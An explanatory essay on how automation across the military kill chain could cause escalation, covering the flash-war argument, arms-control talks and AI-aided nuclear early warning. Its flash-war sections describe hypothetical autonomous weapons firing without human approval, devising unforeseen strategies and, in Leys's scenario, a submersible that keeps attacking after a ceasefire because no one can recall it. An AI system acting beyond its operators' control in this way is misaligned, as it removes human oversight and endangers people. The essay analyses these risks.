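# Where Automation in the Military Kill Chain Creates Escalation Risk

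## The six stages of a strike, and what counts as escalation

A kill chain is the sequence of steps in a military attack, from the first sign of a possible target to the check on whether the attack worked. The US Air Force's version has six stages: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess (F2T2EA). Software now does a growing share of the work in these stages. Strategists disagree about whether that makes a war more likely to start or grow, and about which stage to worry about.

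The six-stage sequence began as a prediction by General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force's chief of staff. In October 1996 he told a symposium that early in the 21st century it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on Earth. The line became an unofficial slogan, and the Air Force later added "engage" and "assess", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

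The slogan came from a specific failure in the 1991 Gulf War, when American pilots hunted Iraqi trucks that carried Scud ballistic missiles, but the trucks' crews could usually fire and drive away before an aircraft found them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* (2003) contrasts that record with the pilots' success against fixed targets, and describes the Air Force's subsequent goal of hitting mobile targets in under ten minutes. So almost from the start, the kill chain was used to identify steps where time could be saved.

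### One launcher, six stages

In this invented case, two countries are at war, and one is looking for a truck-mounted missile launcher that the other hides in a forest. The searching country's air force uses American doctrine, so the account of each stage below follows the U.S. Air Force's manual on choosing and striking targets, *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*.

**Find.** Satellites, drones and radar aircraft watch areas that commanders have named in advance, and intelligence analysts search the results for anything that deserves a closer look. Software can do much of the first pass by comparing new images with old ones and flagging changes. In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive explainer that follows a fictional strike using real types of software, algorithms flag twelve sites of unusual activity in a month. Such tools can struggle to tell a threat from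 ordinary variation. Here, the software flags a long vehicle at the tree line that wasn't there yesterday.

**Fix.** Staff turn more sensors on the vehicle until they can positively identify it and give coordinates precise enough for a weapon. They also estimate how long it will stay vulnerable. Object-recognition software can propose the label "missile launcher", but its neural networks may misidentify objects in some settings and lighting. If the vehicle is really a logging truck, staff should discover that at this stage.

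**Track.** Sensor operators keep the launcher in continuous view while it moves. If they lose it, they return to the fix stage, or even the find stage. Computer vision can follow a moving object from one video stream to the next.

**Target.** The staff who run the current day's air operations decide what effect the strike should have. They check it against the no-strike list, the rules of engagement and the law of war, estimate the harm to civilians, choose a weapon and an aircraft, and obtain approval. According to doctrine, this can be the longest of the six stages.

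The Air Force has also published some of its most striking test results on this stage. In a summer 2025 experiment named DASH 2, it asked software companies to match available weapons to targets that people had already identified. The tools answered in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than human-only teams, with accuracy on par with people, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). A general told reporters that the machines produced ten attack plans in about eight seconds, while the human staff produced three in about 16 minutes, but that some of the machine plans would not have worked (Breaking Defense, 2025). By his figures, the machines were roughly 400 times faster per plan.

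Many human plans are not viable either. In the follow-up, DASH 3, evaluators judged 97 percent of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, against 48 percent of the plans that people wrote in about 19 minutes. That gap somewhat overstates the tool's advantage. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) quotes the colonel in charge as saying that the organizers picked unfamiliar problems to strain the human participants, and that the company behind the winning tool had reformatted the whole briefing package so that its algorithm could process it. None of the six tools was ready for operational use, and drafting a course of action is one of 13 steps toward an executable plan.

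**Engage.** Staff confirm that the target is still hostile, send the order to the weapon's crew, and check that the crew has understood it. The crew then fires. Data links sped this stage up long before the current wave of AI. An Air Force general who flew two training missions around 2000 told Air & Space Forces Magazine that pilots who took directions by voice needed about ten minutes to acquire a target, while pilots with a basic data link saw theirs and attacked in under a minute.

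**Assess.** This stage evaluates whether the strike worked and informs a recommendation to strike again or stop. Drones, satellites and cameras on the munitions supply images, but these are sometimes not enough. After the 1999 air war over Kosovo, experts had to visit sites on foot to learn whether NATO had hit Serbian armor or decoys, and whether the Serbs had dragged wrecks away. The change-detection methods used in the find stage can in principle compare images from before and after a strike.

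### Where a person says yes

Authorization is the human decision to allow a strike, and it comes at the end of the target stage. The early stages are everything before it, which means find, fix, track and most of target. By the time an officer approves the attack on the launcher, software may already have picked out the vehicle, labeled it, followed it and proposed the missile.

How much time the officer has depends on the kind of targeting. Deliberate targeting covers strikes that can be scheduled. Planners work 72 to 96 hours ahead and put each mission into an air tasking order, which sets out a day's flying. The joint force commander approves the planned missions, and authority to engage then passes down to the crews, so the human decision can come long before the weapon's release. Dynamic targeting covers targets found too late for that day's order. Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, the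 steps are the same in substance and differ only in timing. The staff may have to complete all of them within minutes and do several at once.

Mobile targets are not always dynamic targets. If analysts expected the launcher to return to a known shelter, planners could schedule an on-call mission to wait for it. A launcher that appears unexpectedly on a drone feed is a dynamic target, and someone well below the joint commander, such as the chief of the operations center's combat division, may have the power to approve the strike. Certain sensitive targets need approval from someone above the joint commander. If the drone that spotted the launcher also carries a missile, under doctrine the last steps may follow "without the need for" more sensors or a long approval process.

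Automation cannot shorten every delay. If the nearest aircraft is 20 minutes away, no data link can make the strike happen in nine. During the Kosovo war, more than a dozen nations voted on possible targets, and approval took 14 days on average. Air Force planners hated the delay, but allied governments could use that time to object.

### Who did it?

The kill chain presupposes attribution, the judgment of which state or group carried out an attack. None of its six stages includes making that judgment.

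In a variation on the invented case, there is no war yet, and a missile has just hit a port. The launcher could belong to a neighboring state's army or to a militia that the neighbor arms. Military doctrine includes a procedure called combat identification, which classifies an object as friendly, enemy or neutral, then establishes its type and, where possible, its intent. This procedure might establish beyond doubt that the truck in the forest is a launcher of a certain make, but it would not establish whose order the crew obeyed.

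Attribution therefore comes before the find stage, when leaders decide whether to look for targets and in which country. It can come up again during a war, after an attack that might have come from a new participant. The track stage can supply some of the evidence, because staff can play recorded sensor data backward to trace a vehicle to its starting point. American forces used this method in Iraq and Afghanistan to locate base camps. Linking a base camp to a government requires a further inference, for which the sensor record may contain no evidence.

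### Three ways to cross a line

Destroying the launcher may or may not be escalation. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study from RAND, an American policy research organization, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. If both sides have bombed each other's launchers for weeks, destroying one more changes little. If this is the first strike on the opponent's home territory, or the launcher turns out to carry nuclear missiles, the same strike could lead to a different kind of war. Thresholds depend on perception, so the two sides may disagree about whether a strike has crossed one.

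The study separates three mechanisms.

Escalation is deliberate when leaders choose it, even if they misjudge the result. In the First World War, Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare to strangle the British economy. Its leaders knew they were expanding the war, but the United States entered much sooner than they had expected.

Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the act to cross the other side's threshold. Late in NATO's 1995 air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners assigned Tomahawk cruise missiles to an air-defense target because the missiles suited the job. NATO had not used cruise missiles in that conflict before, and Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw their use as a major escalation.

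Accidental escalation starts with a mistake or an unauthorized act. On August 24, 1940, a small group of German bombers hit London by mistake. British aircraft raided Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz.

Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation call for different remedies. Threats can deter deliberate escalation, but they do little to prevent inadvertent escalation, because the side escalating does not realize it has a choice to make. It needs information about its opponent's thresholds. Preventing accidents takes training, reliable equipment and clear orders. Some of these remedies conflict, since deterrent measures can raise the odds of an accident that provokes the enemy.

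Automation could affect all three. The Tomahawk case is the most suggestive, because the planners matched a weapon to a target on military merit by hand, which is roughly what the DASH 2 software did in seconds. The Department of War describes an evaluation that measured the speed, quantity and quality of the options, but does not mention how an opponent might interpret the choice of weapon. A planner in a hurry could also miss this, and planners without such software did miss it in 1995.

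Doctrine gives limited guidance on escalation. The U.S. Air Force manual says that compressing decisions adds risk, and it lists friendly fire, civilian casualties, breaches of the law of war, danger to the attacking crews, and wasted effort as considerations. It does not list escalation, although it does send targets with possible "adverse political ramifications" for special review. A separate RAND report on the vocabulary of escalation found that U.S. Army doctrine and manuals also lack focused guidance on the subject.

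Civilian harm is a separate outcome from escalation. A strike can kill a hundred bystanders without widening the war, or bring in a nuclear power without killing anyone. The two sometimes occur together, since a deliberate attack on civilians is among the acts an enemy is most likely to see as escalatory. But evidence that a targeting system endangers civilians does not by itself show that it widens wars.

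### Weapons that choose and software that recommends

Public argument about military AI often treats two kinds of machine as one. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. This is essentially the definition in the Pentagon's policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported when the current version took effect. Usage elsewhere is looser. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026 while an update of the directive was pending, says that the term has no settled meaning and that people routinely confuse it with related terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

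An AI decision-support system analyzes data and recommends targets or courses of action to people who decide, but does not fire weapons itself. Militaries have used decision-support software since the 1970s, when it relied on intricate decision trees, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026). That paper separates systems that process intelligence from systems that handle target nomination, which means proposing a specific object or person for attack before anyone has approved the strike. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) similarly separates tools that improve what a commander knows from tools that shape the decision itself. The first group includes TITAN, a ground station that gathers and displays battlefield data, and the second includes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project to bring AI agents into military planning. Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for finding targets in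 imagery, is also decision support.

The legal difference is considerable. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not apply to systems that are not weapon systems. On that wording, a standalone program that proposed the launcher as a target would fall outside the directive, however much it influenced the strike. The officer who approved the attack would still be accountable under the law of war and the rules of engagement.

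Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, can make that officer's approval a less effective safeguard. In the Airwars story, software gives a man a score of seven out of ten for likely membership of the enemy force, and seven is the cutoff. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, which includes translated posts she cannot verify, phone contacts and camera sightings. She runs short of time, skips the rest and confirms the score. The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens, but it shows how a required human review can fail without anyone breaking a rule. The bias can be present even when the machine is right, because the analyst may still have approved its answer without checking it.

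### What the diagram leaves out

The six stages are less distinct in practice than on paper. The U.S. Air Force manual describes the process as iterative and sometimes parallel, and an armed drone can combine several steps into one. Allies also divide the chain differently. National comments attached to NATO (2016) targeting doctrine refer to a version with an extra "exploit" step, and Italy's comment places positive identification of a target in the "fix" stage for dynamic targeting. Because the boundaries between stages are imprecise, a claim that the danger lies at one particular stage can only be approximate.

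A bigger limitation is that the chain describes one side's work, while escalation usually takes two. In late 1950, as United Nations forces pushed into North Korea, Chinese leaders tried to signal that they would enter the war. Washington missed the signal because it was too subtle, and *Dangerous Thresholds* adds that Beijing did not realize this. Historians long placed the Chinese threshold at the Yalu River, on the border, but later work with Chinese records suggests that it was the 38th parallel, far to the south. Even a perfect American kill chain would not have included either threshold. The opponent also has its own kill chain, and the launcher's crew may fire early if they believe that someone is about to find them.

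The two main answers to where automation is dangerous are both meant to account for that second side. In the flash-war argument, the danger lies at the engage stage, where autonomous weapons on opposing sides could react to each other faster than people can intervene. In the rival argument, the danger lies in the early stages and in attribution, where faster detection, blame and target nomination could drive escalation even though a human authorizes every strike.

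## The flash-war argument: autonomous weapons that react to each other

The term "flash war" plays on the "flash crash", a sudden stock-market collapse in 2010 that trading algorithms made worse. The idea's best-known proponent is Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon group that drafted the first American policy on autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he warned that a failing autonomous weapon could cause "unintended escalation in a crisis". He used the term "flash war" in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), published in Foreign Policy, and as the title of one part of his book *Army of None*.

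The other main texts come from authors with different goals. Jürgen Altmann, a physicist, and Frank Sauer, a scholar of international relations, belong to a committee that campaigns for arms control of military robots, and they favor a ban on autonomous weapons. Nathan Leys, who was a Yale law student when he wrote for a US Air Force journal, mostly wanted American strategists to think about crises before buying such weapons.

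These papers all focus on the risk at the engage stage, but an autonomous weapon also carries out the earlier stages, since it has to find and identify a target before it can fire.

### From sun glint to counterattack

Altmann and Sauer (2017) describe the mechanism most fully in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*. In their scenario, two sides are in a severe political crisis and both think war could break out. Each has deployed swarms of drones that coordinate among themselves, and the swarms are close together.

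Then a sensor picks up a glint of sunlight, and the software classifies it as a rocket flame. The software has a split second to move the drones out of the way or fire, and drones that wait may be destroyed before they can fire. Altmann and Sauer also list a sudden move by the adversary and a simple malfunction as possible triggers.

If the first swarm fires, the second swarm's sensors now detect a real attack, and its software fires back. The first swarm's sensors then detect a real attack too, so correcting the original mistake would no longer be enough to stop the fighting. After the first shot, which is accidental escalation, the software is responding to attacks as its programmers intended.

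Engineers can't look for such a failure in testing, because neither side has the other's software to test against. Scharre makes the same point about competitors in general, who have no reason to share their algorithms. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, adds that militaries have a reason to keep their weapons somewhat unpredictable, because a more adaptable enemy could exploit perfectly predictable weapons. Experience may not help much either, because both sides will keep replacing their systems, and lessons from a clash between two old systems may not apply to new ones.

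An autonomous weapon could surprise even its own side's commanders. Leys compares this to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which played against itself and developed strategies that experts described as "from an alternate dimension". An autonomous weapon might similarly develop a strategy its commanders had never considered, and that strategy might include shooting first.

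The sun glint is plausible. During the Cold War, false warnings of nuclear attack came from sunlight reflecting off clouds and from a training tape accidentally fed into a warning system. In each case people checked and held back. They had time because the fastest missiles needed 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers needed hours. Altmann and Sauer argue that swarms at close range remove this time, and that militaries will give it up willingly because the side that waits for a person to decide expects to lose.

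### A $23.7 million textbook and a market crash

Interactions between algorithms have already spiraled out of control outside war. Altmann and Sauer recount that in April 2011, two Amazon sellers' pricing programs reacted to each other and raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million.

Michael Eisen, the biologist who publicized the case, worked out the rules. About once a day, one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's price. The other then set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Either rule could make sense alone. The first seller wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition, and the second, Eisen guessed, didn't own the book and needed a margin to buy a copy if someone ordered it. Together, the two rules multiplied the price by about 1.27 each round. At that rate, a $100 book passes $23 million after 52 rounds.

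Prices in this loop kept rising because each full round of repricing left them higher and nobody was watching. Speed was not the cause, since the loop ran for weeks. One of the sellers eventually noticed and intervened, and no one had bought the book.

The flash crash of May 6, 2010, was much faster. The Dow Jones Industrial Average lost nearly 10 percent of its value in minutes. According to the first official report, which Scharre summarizes, an automated program had taken 20 minutes to sell a large position that would normally take several hours to sell. High-frequency trading algorithms, which buy and sell within fractions of a second, reacted to the sale and to each other, and prices collapsed.

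Other researchers and officials have disputed this account. In April 2015, US prosecutors indicted a London-based trader for using his own algorithms to manipulate the market, and a senior regulator said that his conduct was "at least significantly responsible" for an imbalance that contributed to the crash. According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's essay *Preventing a flash war*, human investors also made the crash worse by selling. Scharre concludes that automated trading at the very least worsened the crash.

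That makes the analogy useful, but the crash is better evidence that algorithms can amplify a shock than that they can produce one alone. The indictment also suggests a different military danger. If an outsider can bait trading programs into a harmful reaction, an enemy might be able to do the same to a weapon, which Scharre calls behavioral hacking.

Stock exchanges responded with circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices move too fast. The New York Stock Exchange had introduced market-wide breakers after the crash of October 1987, and after 2010 the markets added breakers for individual stocks. Breakers trip often, and more than 1,000 tripped on one day in August 2015.

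A circuit breaker works because the exchange controls the market and can stop every trader at once. Scharre writes, "In war, there is no arbiter to call 'time out'." Altmann and Sauer likewise note that international politics has no overarching authority to enforce shared rules.

The essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes a circuit breaker anyway. States would agree on a measure of escalation, based on factors such as the number of combatants, the spread of the fronts and the variety of weapons in use. A treaty would require every military AI system to include a breaker tied to that measure. If the fighting grew too quickly, offensive operations would pause or shrink on all sides, while surveillance continued. The essay concedes that an aggressor might take what it wanted without tripping the breaker.

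A circuit breaker would also require each army to trust that the other's weapons had really stopped, whereas a stock exchange doesn't need to trust its traders. A breaker that relied on the number of fronts would miss an exchange of fire that lasted seconds, because that number changes over hours or days.

### What has to be true at once

The mechanism has four conditions:

1. Both sides have weapons that can fire without a person's approval.
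2. The weapons are close enough to hit each other before anyone can check what is happening.
3. Their reactions are coupled: each side's response looks like an attack to the other side's software and triggers a response at least as strong.
4. Nothing pauses the exchange, whether a human check, a limit in the software or an outside authority.

Altmann and Sauer concede that the first condition matters. They write that their escalatory mechanisms "would not take effect" against an adversary without autonomous weapons. A campaign of autonomous drones against a militia with rifles could not become a flash war, though it could kill many civilians.

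Their article gives a separate warning that could still apply to such a campaign. Swarms keep soldiers out of danger, may be cheap and are hard to defend against, and this combination could tempt a government to attack first, though that would be deliberate escalation.

The third condition excludes many existing automatic weapons. The Phalanx, a gun on US Navy ships, can engage incoming missiles without a crew member's approval. Two ships could sit near each other for years with their guns in that mode, because a gun that shoots down a missile does not attack the ship that launched it, so the other ship has nothing to respond to. This changes when a system automatically fires on the source of an attack, which also blurs the line between defense and offense. Altmann and Sauer mention that some advanced defensive systems already fire back automatically, and they use the example to show how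 blurred the line between automatic and autonomous weapons has become.

Evasion matters for the same reason. A swarm that responds to a glint by scattering might calm the situation, or its sudden movement might look like the start of an attack. Altmann and Sauer's list of triggers suggests they would expect trouble either way. The outcome depends on the details of the two sides' programs, which nobody has run together.

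### Missiles still take time to fly

One objection is that even if software decides in a millisecond, the weapon still takes time to reach its target. Suppose that a missile travels one kilometer per second and that people need three minutes to check a warning. If the launcher is five kilometers away, the missile arrives in five seconds, and a force that waits for the check may be destroyed before it is finished. If the launcher is 1,000 kilometers away, the missile takes nearly 17 minutes, which leaves more than 13 minutes after the check.

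Software could fire back instantly in both cases. At long range, though, a military would gain little by letting it, and would risk starting a war over a false alarm. An exception would be a force that expected to lose its launchers or communications before it could respond.

The objection narrows the argument. Flash-war dynamics are most plausible between forces at close quarters, or with lasers and cyberattacks, where the effect comes almost immediately after the decision. Scharre seems to agree. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he raised the flash war as a question, again using the stock market as his example. According to the host, Rodriguez, Scharre thinks logistics constrain physical warfare, while cyberwarfare already moves at machine speed.

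Ammunition imposes another limit. In the worst malfunction that Scharre describes, an autonomous weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets until its magazine is empty. That could be a disaster for everyone nearby, and if every weapon of that type had the same flaw, it could happen in many places at once. But after two swarms destroy each other, someone has to send more weapons for the fighting to continue.

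### Few weapons qualify

The other main objection is that the necessary weapons barely exist. Scharre himself wrote in 2016 that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist", and Altmann and Sauer wrote in 2017 that such weapons were not yet operational.

There are now some reports of fully autonomous weapons in the field. *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* (Scharre, 2024) describes a Ukrainian company, Saker, that claimed in 2023 to have fielded a fully autonomous drone. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) cites activists who say that drones capable of striking independently have appeared in a few conflict zones, but reports no widespread rollout. A flash war requires both sides to have such weapons in the same place, so the conditions for one are even less common.

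Defenders of the argument reply that competition will change this. In March 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only for things that go "faster than human reaction time", such as cyber or electronic warfare. He also said that a competitor might be more willing to delegate, and that the Pentagon would then have to decide how to compete, which he admitted it hadn't fully figured out. He came close to conceding that American restraint would depend on what rivals did.

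Altmann and Sauer also reply that the situation could change quickly. Autonomy is mostly software, and switching some weapons from remote control to autonomous operation might take little more than ticking a checkbox on a screen. The two versions could look identical from outside. A peacetime count of autonomous weapons might therefore be a poor guide to how many would be active in a crisis, and an opponent would have to guess the number.

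This reply works well for crude systems but less well for sophisticated ones. A drone that must tell a tank from a bus in bad weather needs sensors and training data that a checkbox cannot supply. But Altmann and Sauer thought a drone that fires at a simple visual pattern was already feasible in 2017, and a crude drone is also the kind most likely to mistake a glint for a flame.

The flash-war argument draws on markets, Cold War false alarms and accidents such as the Patriot missile system's shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003, and RAND has since explored the question in a wargame. But the argument lacks a recorded case of two states' weapons setting each other off. The evidence supports taking the mechanism seriously, but it gives no basis for estimating how often it would happen.

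### A few fast seconds, then a slow war

Leys's work suggests an answer to the objection about flight times. In the last of his five invented scenarios, an autonomous American combat aircraft over the South China Sea identifies the radar of an autonomous Chinese air-defense system as hostile and attacks first. The clash destroys both machines and the logs that might have shown what they did. Each government accuses the other of provoking the conflict, and a war begins.

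Only the first moments of this war are fast. Over the following days, the two countries destroy much of each other's satellite communications in the region. Before losing contact, American commanders had ordered a handful of stealthy autonomous submersibles to sink any Chinese warship they met. Two weeks later the UN brokers a ceasefire, but one of the submersibles, still out of contact, sinks a Chinese cruiser. American officials have to admit that they cannot call the others off, and China ends the negotiations.

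Autonomy does damage at two points in the scenario, and speed matters only at the first. At the second, the submersible is dangerous because nobody can stop it. Leys connects this to the economist Thomas Schelling's point that a threat works only when paired with a credible assurance. An enemy has less reason to stop fighting if your weapons will keep attacking anyway.

People make the decisions between the first clash and the ceasefire, and Leys's other scenarios show that they could decide differently. In one, a Russian air-defense battery shoots down a Turkish jet carrying prominent politicians, and Moscow blames a possible malfunction in the battery's autonomous targeting system. The United States does not want to fight Russia on Turkey's behalf, and the claim of an accident, true or not, gives it a reason to stay out. "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb", Leys writes,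 though he adds that leaders might hold the weapon's owner responsible anyway.

In another scenario, an American drone rams a Chinese one that has flown too close to a piloted F-35. Nobody dies, and both countries complain and send more patrols. Leys concludes that autonomous weapons may make crises over disputed territory "more likely but less dangerous", because lost machines create less pressure for revenge than dead pilots. He compares Iran's detention of ten American sailors in January 2016, which caused a public outcry, with China's seizure of a US Navy underwater drone that December, which caused little reaction.

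Leys offers these scenarios as illustrations, and they cannot show which path is more likely. But if a brief exchange between machines can start a war only when leaders treat it as an attack, the danger does not lie entirely at the engage stage. Much of it depends on whether anyone can establish what happened and on how leaders interpret the event under pressure.

### Rules for weapons that might meet

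The oldest relevant safeguard is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012, before any of these texts, although Scharre contributed to both. The 2023 version has a general requirement of human judgment and a kind of built-in pause. A weapon that can't complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended must stop or get further input from an operator. The directive also calls for realistic testing against adversaries who adapt.

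These rules are sensible, but they bind only one country. American testers can imitate a Chinese swarm, but they can't run the real one. A weapon that pauses for human instructions also gives up the speed that made autonomy attractive, and the opponent's weapon may not pause. The directive permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, and doesn't cover software that only recommends targets.

An agreement between rivals could do more. In 2021 Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz suggested an international autonomous incidents agreement, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. In that agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for warships and aircraft operating close to each other, including a ban on simulated attacks. An equivalent for autonomous systems could set expectations for how they behave near each other, and give governments a way to discuss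 an encounter before assuming that someone had ordered it. Neither side would have to reveal its software. The agreement would address the second and third conditions, proximity and coupled reactions, without restricting the weapons themselves.

Altmann and Sauer considered a stricter version, in which the major powers would limit or forbid encounters between autonomous weapons, especially swarms, and put targets such as nuclear weapons off limits. They doubted that any state with such weapons would accept the loss of capability. They prefer a ban, but it would be hard to verify, because no state would let a rival inspect its weapons' software, and a cheater could change the code back minutes after an inspection.

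They propose requiring tamper-resistant recorders in all relevant weapons, so that a state accused of using autonomy illegally could produce records of who or what selected the target. These records would help investigators after a violation but would be less useful during a crisis, and in Leys's South China Sea scenario the fighting destroys this evidence.

States have discussed a ban for more than a decade, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. The latest conference ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiating rules. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and did not commit to making it binding, ABC News reported. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view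 it less favorably.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a treaty advocate's account of the last night of the talks. Around 2 a.m., the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts, and by 3:30 the delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and dropped the prohibitions.

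Delegates fought earlier in the week over wording that had little to do with flash wars. According to Løvold, one draft would mainly have specified and codified existing humanitarian law, which governs matters such as the protection of civilians. Altmann and Sauer had objected in 2017 that an agreement centered on compliance with that law would do nothing for strategic stability. Two swarms could both comply fully, attacking only military targets, and still trigger attacks from each other. The convention works by consensus, so any one country can block whatever text the experts produce by 2028.

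## Faster detection and attribution before a human decides

Automation could worsen a crisis even if people make every decision to fire. If leaders use software to conclude sooner that an attack has begun, or who is behind it, they may act sooner on a mistake. A treaty on autonomous weapons would do little about this risk.

Faster detection and attribution can create escalation risk in three ways. False alarms can arrive earlier and look more certain than they are. Each government can fear that its rival, acting on its own fast warning, will strike first. And a government can publicly blame an attacker before anyone has checked the evidence, which makes it harder to back down. But early warning can also give leaders more time to think, so the dispute is about which effect is stronger.

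### What one alarm is worth

Suppose a country divides its watch for missile attacks into equal periods, and an attack occurs in 1 of every 10,000. Its detector catches 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1 percent of periods without an attack. These numbers are invented for illustration. If the alarm goes off, how likely is a real attack?

The answer is about 9 percent. In 10 million periods there are 1,000 attacks, and the detector catches 990 of them. The 9,999,000 quiet periods produce 9,999 false alarms. So only 990 of the 10,989 alarms are real. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

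(0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09

The detector is quite good, but attacks are so rare that false alarms outnumber them ten to one.

A second sensor with the same error rates, whose errors are independent of the first's, would confirm about 980 of the 990 real alarms but only about 10 of the 9,999 false ones. When both sensors give an alarm, the chance of an attack is about 99 percent. If only the first does, the chance drops to about 0.1 percent.

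The American nuclear warning system has a check of this kind. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) describes how satellites detect a missile within seconds of launch, while its engines are burning, and how radars track it separately once it comes over the horizon. Sunlight that causes a false satellite detection shouldn't cause a false radar detection as well.

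### How the second check gets lost

Leaders can lose the second check, from radar, by acting before it arrives. Better software may shorten the time between a satellite's signal and the alarm, but radar still can't detect a missile until it comes over the horizon. In the example, a commander who acts on the first alarm is acting on a 9 percent chance that the attack is real, however fast the alarm came.

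The alarm may also seem more reliable than it is. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) warns that a false positive could be devastating because it is hard to explain how a neural network reached its output. An officer who can't see why the software reported a launch has little basis for disputing the report except a general distrust of the software.

Shared errors are harder to notice. They can arise when two sensors send their data to the same classification software, or when engineers train two separate programs on the same simulated attacks. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), the political scientist Michael Horowitz points out that simulation is hard to avoid because there is no large record of real nuclear attacks to learn from. He counts this among the reasons an early-warning algorithm might fail.

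The table continues the invented example. A "shared" false alarm is one whose cause always fools both sensors.

| What the commander sees | Chance of a real attack |
|---|---|
| One alarm, no word yet from the second sensor | 9% |
| One alarm, second sensor silent | 0.1% |
| Two alarms, fully independent sensors | 99% |
| Two alarms, 1% of the first sensor's false alarms shared | 90% |
| Two alarms, 10% shared | 49% |
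| Two alarms, all shared | 9% |

Even a small overlap in the two sensors' false alarms makes a second alarm much weaker evidence. If one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms also triggers the second, two alarms together are right only about half the time. The commander sees the same two alarms in each of the last four rows, and may not know which row applies.

Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general who once led Project Maven, worries about hidden connections of this sort in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command and communications systems, and many ordinary sensors and intelligence networks feed into them. An error in one model could spread through several of these systems, and senior leaders might not know that AI had shaped what they were reading. Two agencies' reports could then seem to confirm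 each other independently when both depend on the same faulty model.

Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. He was mainly concerned about the systems around them.

The example also depends heavily on the assumed rate of attack. If attacks occur in one in a million periods, two independent alarms imply only about a 50 percent chance that an attack is under way, but if they occur in one in 100, a single alarm implies a 91 percent chance. Nobody knows the real rate for nuclear attack. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* treats this as a central difficulty, because the probabilities may rest on so little evidence that they are "fuzzy".

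Leaders have to guess how likely an attack is, and they will guess higher in a crisis. That may be reasonable, because attacks are more likely then. But it means they will find the same alarm from the same detector more convincing when a mistake would be most dangerous.

### Advice on a short clock

National leaders rarely look at raw alarms. They see a picture of events that staff and software have put together. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, has studied how AI might affect that picture. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Chernavskikh and Palayer (2025) argue that AI can raise the risk of nuclear war even when militaries keep it out of their nuclear systems.

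Decision-support systems can describe a situation, predict what will happen, or recommend what to do. A recommendation to strike is an obvious danger, but the layout or wording of a system that only describes the situation can also push a leader toward escalation.

Prediction works best when the outcome depends mostly on physics, such as where a missile will land. It works less well for intentions. In the invented case of the launcher in the forest, software might estimate how soon the crew could fire, but leaders most need to know whether the crew's government wants them to. Militaries are interested in predicting intentions anyway. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, cite reports that a security consultancy, Rhombus Power, has tested machine learning as a way to anticipate military aggression.

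Time pressure makes all this worse, according to the SIPRI paper, partly because of automation bias and partly because even people who fully understand a system may not have time to check its output. Chernavskikh and Palayer conclude that the main risk is that AI will leave people in the decision without what they need to exercise judgment, rather than remove them from it.

The danger of a mistaken warning depends on the country. Russia and the United States keep some nuclear forces ready to launch within minutes of a warning. China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, so they would have more time to correct a mistake. Some countries let one leader order a nuclear strike, while others may require a collective decision. The paper suggests several layers of human authorization as a safeguard, along with training and backup systems that let operators compare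 information from different sources.

Comparing sources is probably the more valuable of these. If five officials look at the same screen, any of them can object, but they all rely on the same information. If the screen is wrong and nobody has another source, they may all approve the same mistake.

The argument is plausible but mostly conceptual. Chernavskikh and Palayer identify ways decision support could lead to escalation, but do not measure how often it changes a leader's choice.

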